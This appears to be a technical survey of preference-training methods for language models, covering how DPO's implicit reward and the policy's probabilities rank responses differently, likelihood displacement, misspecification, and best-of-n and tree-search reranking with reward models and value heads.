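At β = 0.1, the votes amount to 11 and 69 nats, which would correct many more pairs. Models trained at that setting probably fall well short of their optimum on these pairs, but the range of 19 to 59 points is a poor estimate of the shortfall.

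### What the pairs and labels leave out

The labels came from crowdworkers, website users, raters and GPT-4. None came from the reward models used to train the policies, so a low score can't show that a policy diverges from its own reward model.

People or other models wrote most of the responses in the preference datasets. Anthropic's models produced the ones in HH-RLHF, and Reddit users wrote the ones in SHP. A chat model might never produce either response in a pair, and then the order in which it ranks them has almost no effect on what users see. Suppose training lowers the probability of two mediocre answers by the same proportion and raises the probability of a third, much better one. The policy has improved, but its ranking accuracy on the mediocre pair is unchanged.

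A model that scores low on ranking responses can still produce good output, and a high score doesn't guarantee good output. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that giving better responses a higher probability, or widening the gap between better and worse ones, didn't necessarily improve the performance of its 7-billion- and 35-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues also saw ranking accuracy and output quality diverge as DPO training went on.

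### Tests on the policy's own answers

A researcher could test this more directly by sampling perhaps 32 answers to each prompt from the policy, scoring them with the reward model used to train it, and correlating the scores with the policy's log-probabilities. The researcher would have to compute the correlation separately for each prompt, because scores on different prompts aren't comparable.

If the researcher also had the reference model, they could correlate the reward model's scores with the change in each answer's log-probability during preference training. This second correlation would be perfect at the optimum. If it were high and the first were low, the reference model's probabilities would explain the disagreement. If both were low, training would have fallen short of the optimum. Running both correlations requires the policy, the reward model and the reference model.

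In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) used an RLHF-trained policy, the reward model from the same training, and the model from before RLHF, all built on Llama 2 7B. They took 1,000 prompts from a helpfulness dataset and drew two answers to each from the policy under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They scored the resulting 50,000 answers with the reward model, but compared the scores with each answer's log-probability under the model from before RLHF, not under the trained policy.

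The rank correlation was +0.38 across individual answers, but the correlation between average score and average log-probability was −0.93 across whole batches of answers. The reversal follows from the formula for the optimal policy, under which an answer's log-probability equals its log-probability before training plus its score divided by β, minus a constant. In a large batch of samples, the average log-probability under the policy is close to a fixed value. If that average is fixed, a batch with a higher average score must have a lower average log-probability under the model before training. The −0.93 therefore describes batches, and it doesn't mean that the policy gives lower probability to answers that its reward model scores highly. The researchers made the 50,000 data points behind this figure by resampling the same 25 batches, so it rests on less data than it seems to.

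The +0.38 correlation is closer to what the direct test would measure, but it pools answers to 1,000 prompts. Some prompts may lead to answers that are both probable and high-scoring, which would produce a positive correlation even if probability and score were unrelated among the answers to each prompt.

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families gave higher probability to better answers on six benchmarks, judging answers by correctness instead of a reward model's score. When they pooled answers to different questions, the models with further training after pretraining mostly gave higher probability to correct answers. When they drew 32 answers to the same question, the correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of mathematics problems,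 where the average was positive. Weighting each answer's vote by its probability mostly did worse than a simple majority vote.

This is the closest recent work to the direct test. It suggests that a policy's probabilities are a poor guide to which of its answers is best. But it graded the answers with a benchmark's answer key rather than the scorer that trained the model, and a reward model might rank the same 32 answers quite differently.

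Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured something close to the second correlation. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a stand-in for human raters and trained a smaller preference model on its labels. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies, either offline, on a fixed set of labelled pairs, or online, on the policy's own fresh answers, labelled by the smaller preference model. To see which of two responses a policy favoured, they compared how much preference training had changed each one's log-probability.

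On the fixed pairs, offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy and online policies stayed slightly below 50%, even though the online policies generally wrote better answers. On pairs of their own answers, none of the policies did significantly better than chance. The starting model's preferences or a simple length penalty can't easily explain this result, because measuring the change in log-probability largely cancels both. Tang and colleagues concluded that all their policies were probably far from optimal.

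Two answers from the same policy are often hard to rank because they are similar in quality. The main accuracy figures also use the stand-in for human raters as the judge, not the smaller preference model that trained the online policies. These policies were small even for 2024.

A DPO policy and its reference model together define an implicit reward, so researchers can compare how the reward and the policy rank the same pairs. *RM-Bench* (2024) did this for models trained on four preference datasets. The implicit rewards agreed with the labels on 58% to 62% of pairs, while the policies' probabilities alone agreed on 45% to 54%. For one model, the figures were 58.8% and 44.6%, so the policy and its implicit reward must have ordered at least 14% of the pairs differently, and the true share could be much higher.

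*RewardBench* (2024) also found clear drops in accuracy when it scored ten DPO models without their reference models. The likely cause is the reference model's own preferences, which the policy's probabilities still include. A bias towards short answers can't explain the drops, because the benchmark's preferred responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Chen and colleagues' audit on models from 2025 or 2026. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes a more recent DPO model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, but ranks responses by the model's implicit reward, which agreed with the labels on 55% of pairs, compared with 70% for a dedicated reward model of the same size. The audit's figures describe models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and early 2024, so they can't be used to estimate how current chat models would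 score.

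## Training runs with DPO: the implicit reward and the probabilities part ways

With DPO, anyone who has the policy and the reference model can compute the implicit reward and compare how it and the policy's probabilities rank responses at every step of training.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

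In the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only the gap between two scores, the term with Z(x) cancels. This is what makes the method practical, since computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. The chance that a judge picks the preferred response w over the rejected response l now depends only on the probabilities from two language models. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and fits it to the labels with the loss that developers use for reward models:

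loss = −log σ( β · log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β · log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] ).

The quantity inside σ is the *margin*, the implicit reward of w minus the implicit reward of l. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin starts at zero and the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69.

The trained network therefore ranks responses in two ways. Its implicit reward orders them by how far their probabilities have moved since training began, while its samples depend on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference model gives a preferred answer a log-probability of −120 nats and a rejected answer −100, and training with β = 0.1 moves them to −115 and −105. The implicit rewards are now +0.5 for the preferred answer and −0.5 for the rejected one, a margin of 1.0, and the loss on this pair has dropped to 0.31. But the rejected answer's log-probability is still 10 nats higher,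 so the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce it as the preferred one, down from almost 500 million times before training.

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward splits into a contribution from each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The token-level rewards of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at the altered words. The example was hand-picked, but it suggests that DPO can learn from labels on whole answers which part of an answer is wrong.

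### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues worked out when DPO corrects a wrong ranking. Let c be the reference model's log-odds for the wrong answer, log [π_ref(l|x) / π_ref(w|x)]. The margin can then be written as

β · ( log [π(w|x) / π(l|x)] + c ).

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the first term in the bracket is at least zero, which means a margin of at least βc. A larger margin always gives a smaller loss, so the ranking is correct if and only if

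loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

The table gives this threshold for β = 0.1. Its last column shows how many raters would have to prefer w for the optimal policy to rank the pair correctly.

| c, in nats | Reference model's odds for the wrong answer | Loss at which the ranking flips | Share of raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 150 to 1 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 20 | about 490 million to 1 | 0.13 | 88% |
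| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

A preferred answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one can easily start with c = 50. The pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hard to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

Training also has a weaker effect as the margin grows. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. When a pair with c = 50 is about to flip, the slope is about 75 times smaller than at the start. Pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly have a negative c and a threshold above 0.69, so their loss is below the threshold before training begins.

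To see how often flips happen in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each, and tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly. At the lowest validation loss, where training usually stops, the run had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs and reversed some correct ones. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after that point, when the model was overfitting. The other models and seeds showed the same pattern.

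This fits the audit of released models, in which DPO raised Zephyr's ranking accuracy by less than a point. Chen and colleagues blame the DPO objective, which they consider badly suited to producing high ranking accuracy. Noisy labels probably contribute too. If 73% of raters would choose w in every pair, the best achievable validation loss is 0.58, and a model reaches it with a margin of 1.0 on every pair. At β = 0.1, that margin corrects only the pairs with c below 10. Larger margins would correct more pairs but raise the validation loss, because 27% of the labels favor the other response. A model that had learned the raters' preferences perfectly could therefore leave most of its long pairs in the wrong order. HH-RLHF records only one choice per pair, so we can't tell from its labels how much of the result label noise explains.

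Differences in length don't fully explain the divergence. *SimPO* compared the implicit reward's ranking with a ranking by average log-probability per token, which corrects for length, after DPO training on UltraFeedback. Among the training pairs where the implicit reward was higher for the preferred answer, the average log-probability was higher for the rejected answer almost half the time. A correct ranking by the implicit reward therefore gave almost no information about which answer had the higher average log-probability.

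### Whether correct rankings go with better answers

A policy with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers, so Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. They had GPT-4 judge 500 answers to prompts from the training set.

Over a single pass of DPO training on Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first. As the model's weights moved further from those of the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still decreasing, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

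They also varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying its log-odds in the loss, and c in the theorem, by a factor γ, with nine values from 0 to 2. At γ = 0, any loss below 0.69 means a correct ranking, while at γ = 2 the margin needed to correct a wrong ranking is twice what it is at γ = 1. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference model had a strong influence, but diverged in models that had become very different from it. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Their evidence comes from one small model and an AI judge, and with 500 answers, sampling error alone can shift a win rate by about four percentage points.

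An ablation of SimPO is a sharper test of the same idea. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The ablation used the total log-probability instead, and so trained the uncorrected ranking directly. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers with a correction for length, a Mistral 7B model trained this way won 11.9% of comparisons, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 21.5% for standard SimPO. The model trained on the total also wrote long, repetitive text.

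### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so very different changes in probability can produce the same loss. In the example above, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose from −120 to −115, and that of the rejected answer fell from −100 to −105. If both had fallen instead, to −125 and −115, the margin would still have been 1.0 and the loss 0.31, but the preferred answer would have become about 150 times less likely than before training.

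*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for when the preferred responses become less probable even though the loss goes down. The lost probability must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good, for instance because they say the same thing in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

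Earlier work had attributed the preferred response's loss of probability to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or responses that share many tokens. To exclude these causes, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-token answers. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO. The preferred token lost at least 21 percentage points of probability in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", shifted probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

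This happens because of how a language model scores its next token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and each token in the vocabulary has an output vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". If these output vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little in common with the output vector for "No".

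A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Let "No" have the output vector (2, 0), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). One step in that direction changes the score for "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. In a real model, the output vectors also change during training, which can offset some of this effect.

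For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the hidden vectors along the preferred response to get H_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_l. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w,

and a higher value predicts more displacement. They tested this by training separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES range. On UltraFeedback, the groups with higher scores always lost more probability on their preferred responses, and those with the lowest scores gained. Counting how many edits would turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, although earlier researchers had proposed it.

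Displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe requests in an experiment that used DPO to make them refuse more. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, each wrote two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled the answers, with refusals preferred to compliance and a small reward model breaking ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

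In this failure, unlike the one in the flipping experiment, the implicit reward and the policy both moved away from the intended behavior. A response's implicit reward is positive if its probability has risen since training began and negative if it has fallen. So any harmful answer that gained probability had a higher implicit reward than a preferred refusal that lost some. Checking the implicit reward on the training pairs wouldn't reveal this, since those pairs mostly compared one refusal with another.

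Some loss of probability is nonetheless expected. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues had given a simple argument earlier in 2024. If one samples responses from the reference model and averages their implicit rewards, the result is

−β · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. Take a reference model that gives each of two answers 50%, and a policy that gives them 80% and 20%. The log-probabilities have changed by +0.47 and −0.92, an average of −0.22. Developers often build the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its samples and their average implicit reward should fall. In an experiment on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of the preferred answers did fall after such fine-tuning, and stayed above zero when the researchers skipped it.

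The argument shows that a drop in the preferred answers' log-probability isn't by itself a sign of broken training. The displacement can be harmless or can cause a loss of refusals, depending on where the probability goes, which the argument doesn't establish. The fine-tuning isn't necessary for the effect either, because *Unintentional Unalignment* found similar drops in base models that hadn't gone through it.

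### How well the implicit reward ranks new answers

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalize to unfamiliar data compared with training an explicit reward model. The answer affects how to interpret a disagreement between the policy and its scorer.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit reward models on the same preference data, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and over 90% of the time on other datasets. Across five such settings with other data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It did worse both when the prompts came from a new source and when a different model had written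 the answers.

The gap is puzzling because the two scorers can share the same starting network, data and loss, and differ only in whether the score comes from an added output layer or from the probabilities of the tokens. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to this difference. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden vector that represents the whole text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so raising the score of one usually raises the other's. The implicit reward depends on the particular tokens. Raising the probability of "Yes" takes probability from other tokens at the same position, including "Sure", and lowering the probability of "No" leaves more for "Nope".

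They tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing answers and four disagreeing ones, and trained both kinds of scorer to score the agreeing ones higher. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original answers. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit rewards fell to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had led the implicit rewards to be higher for the disagreeing paraphrases.

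With real datasets and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the differences were smaller and didn't always favour the explicit model:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
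| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was ten points better on mathematics and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. This result also limits what can be concluded from Lin and colleagues' figures, because their unfamiliar data consisted largely of other chat, question-answering and summary datasets, where differences in wording may matter most. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found a tie and Razin and colleagues found a ten-point gap on UltraFeedback, perhaps because they used different models and training settings.

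Another proposed explanation was that the implicit reward is harder to learn, because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them, and for many problems writing is harder. Razin and colleagues refuted this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be extremely hard to find. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but when used as a policy, the same model wrote no correct routes.

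A network can rank answers almost perfectly by implicit reward and still almost always fail when it generates them, because the implicit reward measures only how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. The policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference model finds a correct route once in 10¹⁵ attempts, the trained policy could score every correct route above every incorrect one and still write a correct route only once in 45 billion attempts.

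### When the network can't represent the right policy

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response. In a real network, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that DPO can then produce a policy whose preferences are the reverse of people's, even with unlimited, correctly sampled labels and perfect optimization.

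Their example has three answers, good, fair and bad, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives these answers probabilities in the ratio e^(−θ) : e^θ : 1. At the start θ is zero, so each answer has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes the fair answer more likely and the good one less likely. The policy can't raise both relative to the bad answer.

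Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between fair and bad. Raters choose fair 73% of the time, so DPO fits an implicit reward gap of about 1 between them, which with β = 1 puts θ close to 1. The policy then writes the fair answer 67% of the time, the bad one 24% and the good one 9%, and its average true reward falls from 1.0 to 0.85. If most of the comparisons had been between good and fair, θ would have moved in the opposite direction and the policy would have improved. RLHF with an accurate reward model also moves θ in the direction that improves the policy, because its objective includes the reward of everything the policy writes.

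All three answers started out equally likely, so the implicit reward and the probabilities both rank fair first, bad second and good last. As in the refusal experiment, a test for disagreement between the policy and its scorer would not detect a problem.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response in the loss. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that wouldn't change the RLHF solution near the reference model. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to the implicit rewards of both the good and fair answers. The policy then only has to account for the difference between the two answers, so θ becomes −0.5 and the good answer's probability rises to 51%.

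Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Two existing DPO variants reached 31.7% and 32.6%, so DPO was a fairly weak baseline in this setting. AuxDPO also improved the model's accuracy at scoring preferred responses above rejected ones more than DPO did. With a small Qwen3 model and pairs from RewardBench 2, AuxDPO raised this accuracy by 18% relative to the starting model, whereas DPO lowered it by 8%.

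These gains are consistent with the theory but don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's poor results. The theory describes policies that stay close to the reference model, which requires a large β. Its example has one parameter, while large networks have billions, and we don't know how often they face a trade-off as stark as the one between good and fair.

### What the remedies change

Reference-free losses remove one source of disagreement between the implicit reward and the policy's probabilities. SimPO's reward ranks answers exactly as their average log-probabilities do, but this ranking can still differ from the ranking by total probability when the answers differ in length. Dropping the reference model doesn't end the reliance on particular wordings, since Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards without a reference model also generalized worse than explicit ones.

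SimPO also requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin. Raising this margin made the reward more accurate on held-out pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell, and the preferred answers became less likely on average. *SimPO* acknowledges that without a reference model, a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates. Its experiments avoided this with a low learning rate and varied data, and the policies stayed reasonably close to their starting point.

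Two other remedies deal with displacement. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss rewards the policy for keeping the preferred answers likely, and in the refusal experiment it prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Both remedies leave the reference model's log-odds in the loss, so pairs with a large c remain hard to flip.

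Chen and colleagues recommend better reference models and on-policy pairs, in which the current policy wrote both answers. Such pairs at least contain answers that the policy might give, but they don't guarantee safe training. The models in the refusal experiment had written their own pairs, and the similarity of those answers caused the damage.

On-policy training also needs a way to label the new answers. Lin and colleagues tested two, starting from a Gemma 2B model that had reached a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 after DPO. After two more rounds, the win rate was 11.1% with labels from the model's implicit reward and 13.9% with labels from a separate, explicit reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

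## Search and reranking: letting the scorer choose among the policy's outputs

A researcher can measure a trained policy's unused ability by freezing the policy, letting a scorer choose among several of its outputs, and comparing the results with plain sampling. Because the policy is frozen, any improvement comes from text it could already write. In best-of-n, the scorer chooses among finished responses, while in tree search it guides each response as it is written.

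### What reranking gains from chance alone

For any policy that samples at random, the response the scorer rates highest out of n has a higher score on average than a single response. If the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above.

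A best-of-n gain shows that the policy could score higher, but it isn't evidence of faulty training, because even a perfectly trained policy would show one. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the trained policy's scores have the same distribution, shifted up by 1/β. At β = 0.5, training raises the average score by 2 points, and the best of 16 samples from the trained policy scores another 1.77 points higher on average.

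*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats best-of-n as a policy, which drifts further from the original model as n grows. The usual formula for its KL divergence from that model is log n − (n−1)/n, or 1.84 nats for n = 16. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain in average score can grow no faster than the square root of the divergence, provided that extreme scores are rare enough. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the gain at 1.84 nats is at most 1.92 points. The optimal RLHF policy reaches that limit. Best-of-16 comes close, but it requires writing 16 responses for every one it returns.

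The usual formula can greatly overstate the drift. For example, if a policy always writes the same response, reranking has no effect, so the drift is zero however large n is.

This baseline applies only when the same scorer chooses the responses and measures the gain. With an independent judge, the measured gain may be smaller or negative. Reranking also can't recover a good answer that is missing from the candidates, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out.

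### Tree search with PPO's value head

Liu and colleagues used the value head from PPO to guide the policy it had trained with. Their method, PPO-MCTS, adapts the Monte Carlo tree search that DeepMind used in its Go programs. Before writing each token, it explores possible continuations as a tree in which every branch is a token. One round of exploration, called a simulation, has four steps:

1. Start at the text so far and follow branches to a text that the search hasn't explored. At each fork, take the token with the highest value of Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n). Q is the estimated return after that token, p is the policy's probability for it, N and n count the visits to the current text and to the text after the token, and c is a constant.
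2. Add the policy's k most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. Run the value head on the new text to estimate the return.
4. Pass this estimate back along the path, updating the visit counts and the averages. Each Q includes the penalty for departing from the reference model at that step.

After a set number of simulations, PPO-MCTS picks the next token according to how often the search visited each option.

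The policy's probabilities dominate early in the search, and the value head's estimates matter more as visits accumulate. For example, let c be 1, and let the policy give "bad" a probability of 60% and "person" 10%. If both start with a Q of 0.4, their totals are 1.0 and 0.5, so the search tries "bad" first. Suppose that after 10 visits to "bad" and 5 to "person", the estimated returns are 0.2 and 0.7. With N = 16, the totals are now 0.42 and 0.77, so the next visit goes to "person".

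Liu and colleagues tested this on four tasks. In the first, a GPT-2 model had to continue gloomy openings in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward for PPO. The table gives the share of continuations that were positive and their perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| Method | Positive | Perplexity |
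|---|---|---|
| Model before PPO | 22.6% | 3.50 |
| Model before PPO, best of 50 by reward model | 37.3% | 3.51 |
| PPO policy | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| PPO, best of 50 by value head | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| PPO, best of 50 by reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| PPO, each token chosen by value head | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| PPO, tree search with reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO, tree search with value head | 86.7% | 3.42 |
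| PPO with 4 times more training steps | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO with 9 times more training steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| PPO with 4 times more steps, plus tree search | 96.2% | 3.72 |

The value head was useless for picking finished continuations, but it guided search better than the reward model did. Its training probably explains both results. PPO trains the value head on unfinished text, and Liu and colleagues note that its output after the last token has no reward to match. The reward model learned from complete texts, so it was better at reranking and worse at guiding the tree search.

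Tree search also found continuations that sampling missed. If the classifier that chose among the 50 candidates also judged them, none of the 50 was positive 28% of the time. Tree search could reach more continuations because it considered 50 possible tokens at each step and flattened the policy's probabilities, whereas the baseline sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Some of tree search's advantage over best-of-n may come from this wider choice of text rather than from better selection.

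Human raters favored the search output less consistently than the classifier did. They found it more positive in 49% of comparisons and the plain PPO output more positive in 27%, and the rest were ties. They also found the search output more fluent, by 50% to 37%, but the PPO output more relevant to the opening, by 44% to 37%. When the goal was a negative continuation, search raised success from 65% to 91%, but raters found its output less fluent and much less relevant.

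On the other tasks the gains were smaller:

- **Toxicity.** The researchers drew 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the most toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.124 with search, compared with 0.178 for best of 20 by the value head. Raters found the search output less toxic in 27% of comparisons and the PPO output less toxic in 19%.
- **Background knowledge for answering questions.** A second model used the generated statements to answer common-sense questions. Its accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.1%.
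- **A helpful and harmless chatbot.** The average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate with human raters was 5 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap that small corresponds to a 51% chance of winning.

The rows with extra PPO training show that further training could have achieved much of search's gain on the sentiment task. The original policy had trained for only 100 steps. Four times more training closed about two thirds of the gap to search, and nine times more closed nearly all of it, though the text became less fluent. Search still added 21 points to the policy with four times more training.

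Liu and colleagues estimate that search takes up to two model evaluations per simulation, or about 100 times the compute of ordinary sampling at the settings in the table, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

### Why the value head misleads when it chooses every token

In an ablation with contrary results, Liu and colleagues removed the tree search and let the value head choose each token. The policy supplied a shortlist of likely tokens, the value head scored the text with each one added, and the next token was sampled from a distribution based only on those scores. On the chatbot task, the average reward fell from 1.72 to 0.89. On the sentiment task, success rose by 10 points over plain PPO, but the text had the worst perplexity in the table.

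This wouldn't happen if the value head's forecasts were exact, because always choosing the token with the highest immediate reward plus value would then earn at least as much on average as following the policy.

Part of the damage may occur because the ablation discards the policy's probabilities once it has the shortlist. The optimal policy instead multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by a factor based on value. Suppose two tokens lead to values of 0.55 and 0.62. If an ordinary softmax converts these values into probabilities, the tokens are sampled 48% and 52% of the time, even if the policy gave the first one a probability of 99%. A few such choices can make a sentence incoherent.

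Errors in the value head do further damage, especially after tokens that were rare in its training. Wang and colleagues' *TPPO* explains that when the only reward comes at the end, every position in a response also gets the same training target. The value head has to learn which tokens mattered from differences across many responses.

Choosing the highest forecast also favours tokens whose values the head overestimates. If ten tokens are equally good and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest forecast will be about 0.15 too high on average. If the chosen token is unusual, the head makes its next forecast on text even less like the training data.

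*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors can add up even when the method keeps the reference model's probabilities. In one example, a model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and the goal is to sample evenly from strings without a c. The value function is exact except that it is slightly too high after every a. If the error is 10%, each letter is an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, a count that correct sampling would almost never produce. Every string still avoids c, so the error only changes how often each valid string appears.

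In a second example, the error lowers the reward itself. The model writes zeros and ones, and the reward is the share of ones. At the chosen β, the optimal policy writes a one 73% of the time. If the value function lags by one token, it evaluates the text before the latest choice and so gives both options the same value. The model then continues to write ones half the time, even though the value estimate is never off by more than a factor of two.

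The lagging value shows, one step later, whether the last choice was good. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in VGB, a method that sometimes deletes the latest token and tries again. They prove that for a broad class of value errors, VGB's accuracy doesn't decline as the text gets longer. In experiments on balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB reproduced the target distribution better than simpler sampling methods.

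Tree search offers some of the same protection. If a token's first value estimate is too high, the search visits it more often, but each visit evaluates a longer continuation, and these later estimates lower the average. On the sentiment task, success rose from 64% with one simulation per token to 79% with ten and 87% with fifty.

### Keeping or adding a scorer after training

Many recent reasoning models are trained without a value head, so they have none to reuse. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, replace it by also training the policy, during reinforcement learning, to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether one of its own solutions is correct. This needs no extra data, because the answer checker has already marked those solutions. At test time, the model writes many solutions and takes a vote, weighting each by its probability of "Yes".

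With 512 solutions per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored about 4% higher on MATH500 than one without the extra training. But training a model to judge solutions can make it worse at solving problems. Under GRPO, giving more weight to the judging task raised judging accuracy from about 50% to 80% but cut the share of problems solved in one attempt from about 54% to 35%. With another training method that uses no value head, moderate weight on judging improved both judging and solving.

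Sareen and colleagues also trained a model with PPO and used its value head to weigh solutions. This worked, though less well than the Yes-or-No method. It worked best when they averaged the head's values over the whole solution instead of using only the value at the last token, which is consistent with the value head's failure to pick finished continuations in Liu and colleagues' work.

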